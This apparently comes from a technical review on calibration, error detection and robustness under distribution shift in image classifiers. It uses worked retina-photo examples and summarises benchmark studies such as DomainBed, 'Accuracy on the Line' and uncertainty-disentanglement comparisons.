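Suppose a classifier sorts ten retina photographs into "refer" and "do not refer". Five of its answers have a confidence of 0.99, and four of those are right. The other five have a confidence of 0.90, and three are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.19 and 0.30, and their average, the ECE, is 0.245. The AUROC for error detection is calculated by pairing each of the three mistakes with each of the seven right answers, which gives 21 pairs. The mistake has the lower confidence in eight pairs and the same confidence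 in ten. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 13/21, or about 0.62.

Now apply temperature scaling with $T = 3$, which divides the logits by three. With two classes, a confidence $p$ becomes

$$p' = \frac{p^{1/3}}{p^{1/3} + (1-p)^{1/3}}$$

so 0.99 turns into about 0.82 and 0.90 into about 0.68. The ECE falls to about 0.05. The AUROC is still 13/21, because the photographs are in the same order as before. If the clinic refers the five least certain photographs to a doctor, the classifier gets 80% of the rest right, with or without scaling.

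Calibration does affect abstention if the clinic sets its threshold as a probability. Suppose the clinic accepts any answer with a confidence of at least 0.80. It would accept all ten answers before scaling, at 70% accuracy, and only the better five afterwards. But it could have selected the same five answers using the unscaled confidences, by checking past cases and setting the threshold at 0.95.

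With more than two classes, temperature scaling can slightly change the order of predictions ranked by confidence. For example, a model might assign one photograph class probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19, and another 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. With $T = 2$, the first photograph's confidence drops from 0.62 to 0.47, while the second's drops only from 0.60 to 0.52, so the second now ranks higher. This happens because scaling raises the probabilities of two plausible alternative classes in the first photograph but only one in the second.

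### Training methods for calibration

Changes of this kind rarely help. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that temperature scaling slightly worsened error detection when they fitted $T$ on held-out data. Even when they chose the best $T$ for the test set, the improvement was negligible.

They also tested mixup, label smoothing, focal loss and two other methods that act during training. CS-KD penalises a network for giving different predictions to images of the same class, and L1 penalises the size of the logits. Mixup and focal loss improved calibration. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, mixup cut the ECE from 4.14% to 2.97%, and focal loss cut it to 1.60%. The table gives the same network's AUROC for error detection, in percent.

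| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.76 | 85.00 |
| Mixup | 86.93 | 84.03 |
| Label smoothing | 81.89 | 82.85 |
| Focal loss | 90.70 | 84.22 |
| CS-KD | 85.89 | 83.98 |
| L1 penalty | 87.19 | 82.73 |

Focal loss barely changed the result on CIFAR-10, but label smoothing made it nearly nine points worse. Zhu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test on three other architectures, and ordinary training had the highest AUROC on all of them. They found a similar pattern with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

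They argue that these methods reduce overconfidence by bringing average confidence into line with accuracy, which also makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. Label smoothing, for instance, increased the overlap between the confidence scores of right and wrong answers.

Label smoothing was also part of the training recipe that helped Vaze and colleagues detect unknown classes on TinyImageNet. The datasets and networks differ, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the same technique can improve the detection of new classes while worsening the detection of a classifier's own errors. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports that many popular OOD detection methods also hinder error detection, whether they change the training or only the score.

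Calibration and error detection can improve together. Zhu and colleagues propose training methods that look for "flat minima", settings of the network's weights where small changes barely affect the loss. A small change to the weights is unlikely to overturn a right answer that has a large margin over the alternatives, so they expected flatness to go with clearer separation between right and wrong answers. They report that combining two such methods improved both error detection and calibration.

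### Four fields and a common measure

AUROC can mislead when a technique changes the classifier as well as its confidence. Suppose one classifier makes 10 mistakes on 100 photographs and has an error-detection AUROC of 0.80. A second makes 20. It separates 10 of these from its right answers as well as the first classifier does, and gives the other 10 less confidence than any right answer. Its AUROC is therefore higher, at 0.90, even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

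Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, raise this objection against research on misclassification detection, which uses AUROC to evaluate how well scores rank errors. They compare that field with three others that also claim to detect a classifier's failures. Selective classification studies abstention. Research on OOD detection tests whether a score flags unusual inputs, even if the classifier labels them correctly. Research on predictive uncertainty often uses measures such as log-likelihood, which mix calibration with ranking and apply only to methods that produce probabilities. Each field has its own measures and baselines, so researchers had never compared similar methods directly.

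Jaeger and colleagues propose that all four use the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. To compute it, one sorts $n$ answers from most to least confident, finds the error rate among the top $k$ for every $k$, and averages:

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\text{mistakes among the } k \text{ most confident answers}}{k}$$

Suppose four answers, ordered from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. The error rates for the top one, two, three and four answers are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and their average, the AURC, is about 0.146. Ranking the wrong answer last lowers the AURC to 0.0625, and correcting that answer lowers it to zero.

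In some of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, mixup worsened AUROC but improved AURC. With a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, it lowered AUROC slightly, from 87.75% to 87.47%, and lowered AURC, where lower is better, from 0.0520 to 0.0505. AURC improved because the network made fewer mistakes, even though its confidence scores ranked them slightly less well. On CIFAR-10, mixup made both measures worse on every architecture.

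Jaeger and colleagues tested scores from all four fields on six datasets, including wildlife photographs (iWildCam) and medical images (CAMELYON). They used ordinary data, corrupted data, new subclasses of known classes and entirely new classes. For new classes, they excluded the classifier's mistakes on known classes, so that the result would reflect only how well a score separates new classes from correct answers. The table shows AURC in percent (lower is better) for some of the scores on convolutional networks. The new classes come from TinyImageNet.

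| Score | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, corrupted | CIFAR-100, new classes | iWildCam, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 7.0 | 28.9 | 32.1 | 6.2 |
| Maximum softmax with dropout | 6.7 | 26.9 | 31.8 | 5.3 |
| Maximum logit | 8.8 | 31.2 | 27.0 | 9.0 |
| ConfidNet | 7.3 | 29.0 | 28.5 | 14.3 |
| DeVries and Taylor's score | 9.1 | 32.7 | 33.8 | 9.6 |

The dropout version runs the network 50 times on each image, switching off a different random set of units each time, and averages the probabilities. ConfidNet trains an extra part of the network to predict the probability of the correct class. DeVries and Taylor designed their score for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

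None of the specialised methods beat the softmax scores across all the tests. With or without dropout, maximum softmax was best or close to best on ordinary data, corruptions and new subclasses. New classes were the only test where other scores often did better. The maximum logit, which worked well in open set research, had a clear advantage on the TinyImageNet classes but was worse than softmax at ranking ordinary mistakes. It wasn't reliably better on new classes either, scoring 54.4% against 53.3% for maximum softmax when the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers.

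A Mahalanobis score on a vision transformer, a different type of network, had similar strengths and weaknesses. On CIFAR-100, it had a better AURC than maximum softmax for new classes from CIFAR-10 (21.9% against 23.8%) but a much worse one for new subclasses of known classes (15.8% against 7.0%).

Softmax did not always perform best. On ordinary CAMELYON images, ConfidNet had an AURC of 0.5%, compared with 1.0% for maximum softmax, and it was also better under shift. However, results on CAMELYON varied a lot from run to run, and ConfidNet did poorly on iWildCam, so choosing it on the basis of one success is risky.

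ConfidNet's ranking also depends on the measure. Its original paper reported a better AUROC than softmax with dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and softmax with dropout had a better AURC than ConfidNet on both datasets.

Rounding errors may have made softmax look worse in other studies than it really is. A standard 32-bit number can't distinguish 0.99999999 from 1, so very confident predictions can all end up with a confidence of exactly 1 and can then no longer be ranked. With the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found such errors for 82% of the images. The AUROC for error detection was 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit ones. Temperature scaling before the softmax step also reduces the problem, so in this case it can improve the ranking by preserving differences that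 would otherwise be rounded away.

### Nineteen methods across thirteen tasks

Jaeger and colleagues combined error detection and abstention in one number but treated calibration as a separate task. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 methods on 13 tasks, scoring each task separately. Several of these tasks measure the same ability in different ways. For example, three concern abstention, and four compare the model's uncertainty with disagreement among human annotators.

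On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues started every method from the same pretrained ResNet-50, so architecture can't explain the differences between methods. They trained each for 50 more epochs, with a search for good settings and five random seeds, but left out one method because of memory and stability problems. Many of the methods produce a distribution of possible predictions, which can be turned into a single score in several ways. The researchers tried up to fourteen ways and reported the best for each task, so a method that did well on two tasks may have used a different score for each.

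For OOD detection, they mixed clean ImageNet photographs with corrupted ones at severity two of ImageNet-C's five levels. The classes were the same, so the task was to notice a change in image quality. The Mahalanobis method did best. This version measures how unusual an image looks at several layers of the network and adds up the results:

$$u(x) = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell\, K^{\ell}(\hat{x}^{\ell})$$

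Here $K^{\ell}$ is the Mahalanobis score at layer $\ell$, and $\hat{x}^{\ell}$ is the image after a small alteration meant to make clean and corrupted images easier to separate. The weights $w_\ell$ come from a simple classifier trained on a held-out mix of clean images and images corrupted at severity two. Mahalanobis was the only method tuned on corrupted examples, and those examples had the same severity as the corrupted test images.

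Two kinds of ensemble overtook Mahalanobis at severity three, and it did worse than an ordinary network at severities four and five. Almost every method improved as severity rose, because stronger corruptions are easier to notice, but Mahalanobis improved less. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that weights fitted to severity two don't generalise well to stronger corruptions. DDU also measures how unusual an image's features are, but it had no corrupted examples for tuning and was the worst method at severity two, with an AUROC of 0.675. Mahalanobis's lead therefore probably came more from its tuning data than from the general idea of measuring unusual features.

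Mahalanobis scores also could not rank the network's mistakes on clean images, and they were unrelated to disagreement among annotators. Mucsányi and colleagues see the second result as a possible strength, because such a score might complement an ordinary confidence score.

Different methods did best at error detection. Most methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of the ordinary network's, but two evidential methods, EDL and PostNet, were considerably better. An evidential classifier produces a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities for an image, rather than a single set, so its output also shows how uncertain those probabilities are.

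The evidential networks lost their advantage on abstention. Mucsányi and colleagues scored this task by the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which also depends on accuracy, and these networks were less accurate. When the researchers required similar accuracy from all methods, the evidential networks lost their lead in error detection too. This fits Jaeger and colleagues' warning about AUROC, since some of the extra mistakes may have been easy to detect.

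On abstention, every method except Mahalanobis scored above 0.91, and only a few did better than the ordinary network. Most of these methods therefore offer little benefit to someone who wants a ResNet-50 to abstain on its least certain ImageNet photographs.

For calibration, the ranking changed again. Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation, which estimates how uncertain the last layer's weights are, detected errors only as well as the ordinary network but had a much lower ECE. Both adjust their probabilities using held-out data, which helped with calibration just as data matched to its task helped Mahalanobis.

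### Correlations between the tasks

Mucsányi and colleagues also measured how well the methods' performance on one task correlated with their performance on another. They describe most of the correlations on ImageNet as only medium. The exception was OOD detection, which did not correlate with the other tasks. The area under the accuracy-coverage curve correlated strongly with accuracy, as expected from its definition.

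Two measures of abstention can give different results. Both rAULC and E-AURC try to correct for the classifier's accuracy, so that a classifier that makes many mistakes can still score well if its confidence scores rank its predictions well. But rAULC had a correlation of 0.98 with the AUROC for error detection, while E-AURC stayed closely related to the uncorrected area under the risk-coverage curve. Any claim that a method abstains well after correcting for accuracy therefore depends on which correction was used.

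These correlations are more informative about techniques than correlations among unrelated published models, because the methods share a network and a training procedure. But the correlations include three versions of each method's score, which are not independent, and any method that changes accuracy can affect several measures at once.

### Splitting uncertainty into two scores

If one score can't serve every purpose, a model might produce two. Researchers often distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A blurred photograph that could show either of two diseases should have high aleatoric uncertainty, while a clear photograph of an unfamiliar disease should have high epistemic uncertainty.

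A common formula starts with several predictions for the same image, for example from separately trained networks. If $\pi$ is the set of class probabilities from one network, $\bar{\pi}$ is their average and $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{\pi})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(\pi)\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar{\pi}) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(\pi)\bigr]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

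Suppose two networks both assign a probability of one half to each of two diseases. The total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric, because the networks make the same evenly split prediction. If instead each network assigns a probability of one to a different disease, the average is still one half for each disease and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic because the networks' predictions differ.

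Mucsányi and colleagues found that the two parts are strongly correlated in practice. On ImageNet, their rank correlation was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that allow the split, and reached 0.99 for some. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, which gives the network less to learn from. Using a related formula, the researchers estimated this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. The score meant to measure epistemic uncertainty was also often not the best at detecting corrupted images.

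Jaeger and colleagues found something similar. As the theory predicts, the aleatoric part (averaged entropy) generally ranked mistakes better on ordinary data, but the epistemic part had no corresponding advantage under distribution shift. Splitting one model's uncertainty by this formula therefore doesn't seem to produce separate scores for ambiguous and unfamiliar images.

### Does calibration survive distribution shift?

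A clinic usually fits $T$ on photographs like those in its training data. Suppose it then buys a new camera, and the classifier from the retina example gets only 40% of the photographs right in each group, with the same confidences as before. With $T = 3$, the scaled confidences are still 0.82 and 0.68, and the ECE rises from about 0.05 to 0.35. Without scaling, the ECE would be 0.545, so temperature scaling still helps, but the probabilities are no longer trustworthy.

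Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested real networks on shifted data. They fitted each method without using shifted data, then applied 16 types of corruption at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also tested a model that predicts advertisement clicks on the Criteo dataset, randomly replacing some categorical inputs, such as product or website codes, to imitate changes over time. The table gives the median ECE across all shifted versions of each dataset and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

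| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Criteo, median | Criteo, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

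Temperature scaling kept part of its benefit on images, but that benefit shrank as calibration became harder. On ImageNet, it cut the median ECE by 29% and the upper quartile by 21%. On the advertising data, it made calibration worse than no scaling.

Ensembles held up best on the corrupted images. To check whether this came from their greater total size, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single networks, but found no improvement under moderate or strong corruption. Five networks were enough for most of the benefit. On the advertising data, dropout had a lower ECE than an ordinary network, but ensembles did not. Ensembles still had the best median result there on the Brier score, which measures the quality of the predicted probabilities as a whole.

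Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on ordinary test data does not usually mean better calibration under shift. Five years later, Mucsányi and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, but found that uncertainty estimates were robust to corruption and that two methods even became better calibrated.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Mucsányi and colleagues compared ECE on clean images only with ECE at the mildest corruption level, severity one. Ovadia and colleagues also found that temperature scaling gave a low ECE under mild shift, and that calibration worsened as the corruption grew stronger. The later result therefore doesn't show that calibration would hold under severe corruption. Mucsányi and colleagues also used a different network, a pretrained model fine-tuned with a newer training recipe.

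Their evidence on ranking errors is stronger because it covers all five severities. Accuracy fell below 25% at the highest severity, but the AUROC for error detection stayed almost constant for every method except Mahalanobis. A network can therefore become far too confident overall and still tend to give its mistakes less confidence than its correct answers. A clinic with a new camera might still be able to use the network's confidence scores to decide which photographs a doctor should see first, even if it could no longer read them as probabilities. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's wide range of photographs may explain this robustness, since error detection on CIFAR-10 deteriorated along with accuracy.

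## Do results on one dataset hold on another?

Mucsányi and colleagues repeated their whole ImageNet comparison of uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10, a dataset many papers in this field use. On nine of the thirteen tasks, the ranking of the methods on CIFAR-10 had a rank correlation of 0.5 or lower with their ranking on ImageNet. Error detection under corruption held up on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

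### What a rank correlation of 0.5 means for a choice

To compute a rank correlation, one ranks the $n$ methods on each dataset and takes the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each method. If there are no ties,

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about zero if they are unrelated. Suppose methods A, B, C, D and E rank first to fifth on CIFAR-10, and third, first, fourth, second and fifth on ImageNet. The squared differences in rank add up to 10, so $r_s$ is 0.5. Someone who picked A for its CIFAR-10 result would get the third-best method on ImageNet, and three of the ten pairs of methods would swap order. Since 0.5 is the upper limit for those nine tasks, some of the real rankings may have changed more than this.

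A rank correlation doesn't show how much a wrong choice hurts performance. On ImageNet, most of the methods had nearly the same AUROC for error detection, so picking the wrong one would do little harm, and chance alone could reorder them. A wrong choice can do much more harm in OOD detection, where ASH went from worst of four detectors on CIFAR-10 to best on ImageNet.

Some findings held on both datasets. Splitting a model's uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part failed on CIFAR-10 too, where the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.93 for eleven of twelve methods. The findings on calibration under mild corruption did not hold. A shallow ensemble, one network with several output layers, became better calibrated when ImageNet images were mildly corrupted but considerably worse calibrated when CIFAR-10 images were.

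Mucsányi and colleagues found steadier uncertainty on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but they used a pretrained ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a wide residual network for CIFAR-10. The difference could come from the larger dataset, the network or the pretraining, so the experiment can't establish their claim that the robustness problem "gets resolved by scaling to a larger dataset".

### From ImageNet to detection and segmentation

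People more often adapt an ImageNet classifier to a task of their own than use it to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The trained network they start from is called a backbone. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested whether robustness to corruption remains after a network is adapted. They adapted networks to object detection on the COCO dataset, which requires drawing a box around each object, and to semantic segmentation on ADE20K, which requires labelling every pixel.

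They compared four backbones. Three were ResNet-50s: one with ordinary training, one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, and one trained with ANT, a method that augments images with noise. The fourth was Swin-T, a small vision transformer that handles an image at several resolutions. It had about as many parameters as a ResNet-50 (28 million versus 25 million) and no special robustness training.

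After adaptation, Yamada and Otani applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to the new test images. They measured the share of its clean performance $P_{\mathrm{clean}}$ that each system lost, where $P_c$ is its performance under corruption $c$:

$$\mathrm{drop} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} P_c}{P_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

The table gives the percentage drop in score from clean to corrupted images when the backbone stayed frozen and only the new parts of the system were trained. For example, a detector that scores 40 on clean images and averages 30 on corrupted ones has a drop of 25%.

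| Task and corruption | Ordinary ResNet-50 | ANT | DeepAugment with AugMix | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, noise | 36.1 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 18.0 |
| Detection, blur | 44.0 | 39.3 | 29.3 | 38.2 |
| Detection, digital | 21.2 | 17.7 | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Detection, weather | 17.6 | 16.2 | 11.3 | 10.1 |
| Segmentation, noise | 49.0 | 17.8 | 20.1 | 13.6 |
| Segmentation, blur | 29.4 | 23.4 | 19.5 | 23.5 |
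| Segmentation, digital | 17.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 16.4 |
| Segmentation, weather | 25.7 | 25.6 | 19.1 | 14.3 |

With a frozen backbone, robustness to corruption carries over to new tasks. Both augmentation methods reduced the drop in every row, although ANT made almost no difference to segmentation in bad weather. Swin-T also did well, with the smallest drop in three rows.

Freezing the backbone usually gives worse results on clean images, so most people fine-tune the whole network. Yamada and Otani expected this to erase some of the robustness that augmentation had put into the weights, but to preserve any advantage that came from the architecture. The results fit this expectation. After full fine-tuning, the two augmented ResNets were still more robust than the ordinary one on detection and segmentation, but Swin-T was the most robust on both. On ImageNet-C, the best of the four had been the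 network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. When they fine-tuned the same backbones to classify CIFAR-10 images, the gain from augmentation disappeared, and the ordinary ResNet-50 was the most robust.

Another experiment supports the idea that fine-tuning erases robustness. Yamada and Otani fine-tuned a ResNet-50 trained with PRIME, a different augmentation method, at several learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. With lower learning rates, scores dropped less between clean and corrupted images. However, scores on clean images were also lower, and the detector scored lower on corrupted images too, even though it kept more of its robustness.

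The same problem affects their results for adversarially trained ResNets. Of four such networks, the one trained against the weakest attacks was the most robust on ImageNet-C and had the largest drop after fine-tuning for detection or segmentation. But the networks trained against stronger attacks scored lower on clean images, so their scores had less room to fall.

Yamada and Otani conclude that architecture contributes more to transferable robustness than augmentation does, but they acknowledge that they compared only two architectures. They also fine-tuned Swin-T with the settings from its original paper and the ResNets with a software library's defaults, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

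### Specialised methods under equal tuning

In domain generalisation, researchers train a classifier on data from several sources, called domains, and test it on a domain left out of training. The domains might be photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects, or pictures from wildlife cameras in different places. Researchers have designed many specialised methods to find whatever stays constant across the training domains, hoping it will also hold in the new one. CORAL, for example, trains the network to produce features with the same average and covariance in every domain. Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, trains it to produce features for which the same final classifier works best in every domain.

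Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested thirteen such methods against ordinary training, which pools all the domains and minimises the average loss. Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven datasets, and each domain takes a turn as the unseen one. For each test domain, they tried 20 randomly drawn combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, for every method. They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 58,000 models in total.

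They also had to decide how to pick the best of the 20 settings, since a developer has no data from the unseen domain. One way is to pick the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. Another is to leave out one training domain at a time, test on it, and pick the setting with the best average. For comparison, they picked settings using images from the test domain, a method they call an oracle and don't consider a valid benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the seven datasets.

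| Method | Training-domain images | One domain left out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| SagNet | 67.2 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
| RSC | 66.1 | 62.7 | 68.2 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| MMD | 63.3 | 60.7 | 66.9 |

When settings were chosen on training-domain images, nine of the thirteen specialised methods scored below ordinary training, and the best scored 0.9 points above it. CORAL led ordinary training by 1.8 points when settings were chosen by leaving one domain out, which contradicts Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's statement that no method wins by more than one point under any selection rule. They report that no improvement was statistically significant.

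RSC's advantage over ordinary training on PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, disappeared when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz retested it in DomainBed. RSC's original paper reported 87.8%, while ordinary training in DomainBed reached 85.5%. Run under the same conditions as ordinary training, RSC reached 85.2%. The advantage might have come from more favourable tuning in the original paper, or DomainBed's 20 trials might have missed RSC's best settings.

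The near-ties are also partly due to how the methods are designed. Many of them add a penalty to the ordinary loss, and setting that penalty to zero turns them back into ordinary training. If a method doesn't help on some dataset, a good search will tend to find settings that switch it off.

A larger network helped far more than any of the specialised methods. Replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised average accuracy by 3.7 points, or by about five points on the five datasets where the network changed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the accuracy of an ImageNet-pretrained network on a new domain depends mainly on its accuracy on ImageNet.

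With training-domain selection, CORAL matched or beat ordinary training on all seven datasets, by at most 2.2 points. ARM had the highest score on one dataset, at 56.2% against 51.5% for ordinary training, and a developer who saw only that dataset would have preferred it. On another dataset, however, ARM fell more than five points behind.

### Accuracy on the line

If ordinary accuracy largely determines accuracy on new data, a specialised method has little left to improve. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how widely this relationship holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data. They rescaled both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which has nearly the same effect as the logit scale used to define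 effective robustness.

On many pairs of datasets, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line when plotted by their accuracy on each. $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy on the second dataset that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for ImageNet and ImageNetV2, 0.997 for CIFAR-10 and a newly collected version of it, and 0.984 for satellite images and ones from later years. When Miller and colleagues changed a network's size, regularisation or training length, the network moved along the line. The $R^2$ values are this high partly because the models range from poor to excellent, so a gap of a point or two between good models hardly affects the fit.

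Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and the examples of each form a round Gaussian cloud of width $\sigma$ centred on $y\mu$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ is then correct with probability

$$\mathrm{acc} = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right)$$

Now suppose the data shift, so that the centre moves from $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length one, and the width changes from $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. Putting the new values into the formula gives

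$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shifted}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ordinary}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction. With many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so this term is nearly zero and the relationship is nearly a straight line. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, any linear classifier with 95% accuracy on the original data will get about 87.5% on the shifted data, and any with 90% will get about 81.5%, however it was trained.

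The derivation also shows when the line should break. The last term no longer vanishes if somebody chooses $\Delta$ with knowledge of the classifier, as an attacker does, or if pretraining data contained information about the shift. The line can also disappear if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Adding equal noise in every direction does this to real images, which vary much more in some directions than in others. With Gaussian noise of this kind on CIFAR-10, $R^2$ was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images.

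### Where the line fails

Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue samples from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. The hospitals stain and photograph their samples differently. Miller and colleagues trained models on it, and those with about 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals had anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% on a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Strong data augmentation reduced it considerably, so on this dataset a technique could make a difference that accuracy on the familiar hospitals would not show.

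Results were less regular on wildlife photographs from new camera locations than on the satellite images. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed one line ($R^2$ = 0.881), and models trained from scratch followed a different one ($R^2$ = 0.536).

*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022) examined how typical the line is by fine-tuning more than 31,000 networks from nine ImageNet-pretrained architectures and comparing them on 172 pairs of training and shifted datasets. Accuracy on the shifted data rose in a clear line with ordinary accuracy on only some of the pairs. On others, models with almost the same ordinary accuracy, usually close to 100%, had very different accuracies on the shifted data. On still others, every model failed after the shift, or the two accuracies had no visible relation.

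Where models had equal ordinary accuracy, the order of the architectures on shifted data looked largely random from one pair of datasets to the next. Wenzel and colleagues argue that if the ordinary test were merely too easy to separate good networks from bad ones, the same architectures should win on every such pair. But averaged over all the datasets, the architectures came in nearly the same order on ordinary and shifted data. The best had average error rates of 10.1% on ordinary data and 36.4% on shifted data, and the worst had 14.5% and 44.3%. An average over many datasets can therefore be a sensible basis for choosing an architecture even when a single dataset is not.

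Wenzel and colleagues never found shifted accuracy falling as ordinary accuracy rose, and they conclude that maximising ordinary accuracy is still a good strategy. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) disputes this. It reports this inverse pattern on several real datasets and argues that earlier studies could have missed it because of the models they selected. The objection could apply to Wenzel and colleagues, who narrowed their training settings in advance to a few that included the best-performing models.

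A falling line can arise when a classifier relies on a clue that is only accidentally related to the answer. Suppose most photographs of diseased eyes in a training set come from a hospital whose camera leaves a dark border. A classifier that uses the border might reach 95% on ordinary test data, and one that ignores it 90%. At a new clinic where the border appears mainly on photographs of healthy eyes, the first might drop to 60% while the second stays at 90%. If the border still goes with disease at the new clinic, the first classifier will score higher there too because it uses the border.

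*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks are poor tests of whether a method has learned to ignore clues that reverse in new data. If models' accuracy on the shifted data rises closely with their accuracy on the original data, the shift probably doesn't reverse any clue that matters. On this view, the ties in DomainBed may be due to its datasets as much as to the methods tested.

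One of the seven datasets, Colored MNIST, does reverse a clue. A digit's colour predicts its label, but the relation changes between domains. With settings chosen on training-domain images, IRM and ordinary training were almost level, at 52.0% and 51.5%. With settings chosen by the oracle, IRM reached 67.7% and ordinary training 57.8%. Choosing settings by ordinary accuracy would therefore have hidden most of this gain. The gain did not extend to real images. IRM scored below ordinary training on all five non-digit datasets, even with settings chosen by the oracle.

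### Why a result may not carry over

Most of these studies changed several things at once when they changed the dataset, which makes the cause of a failure hard to identify. Dataset size is the factor tested most directly. Miller and colleagues trained networks on random portions of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80%. Training on fewer images lowered accuracy but did not change the linear relation between accuracy on the two test sets. Dataset size can still change which method is best. With a tenth of the training data, the Mahalanobis detector lost its lead over ODIN. Wenzel and colleagues found that fine-tuning the whole network was better on most tasks with all the data, but with ten images per class, training only the final layer was better on 40% of tasks.

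The pretraining data sometimes matter too. Networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for satellite images but not for wildlife photographs. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which would help with a wildlife camera in a new position but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above. None of these studies varied the similarity between pretraining and target data while keeping everything else fixed. That similarity might also explain why robustness carried over to COCO and ADE20K but not to the tiny images of CIFAR-10, though Yamada and Otani did not test this.

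Tuning can produce differences as large as the gains papers report. In DomainBed, changing only the rule for choosing settings lowered the accuracy of ordinary training from 66.6% to 63.2%, a bigger change than CORAL's advantage under any rule. When a method does well in its own paper and poorly elsewhere, unequal tuning may therefore be the reason, rather than a difference between the datasets.

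The kind of shift can reverse the relation between two measures. Wenzel and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between calibration and accuracy on shifted data for a set of wildlife photographs, and a strong negative one for satellite images. Tests on corrupted images predicted accuracy on shifted data better for models trained on artificial images, such as sketches, and tested on real ones than for models trained on real images and tested on artificial ones. Across all pairs of training and test datasets, accuracy on corrupted images added little to what ordinary accuracy predicted. Robustness on shifted versions of ImageNet likewise predicted little about a fine-tuned network beyond what its accuracy on the original ImageNet did.

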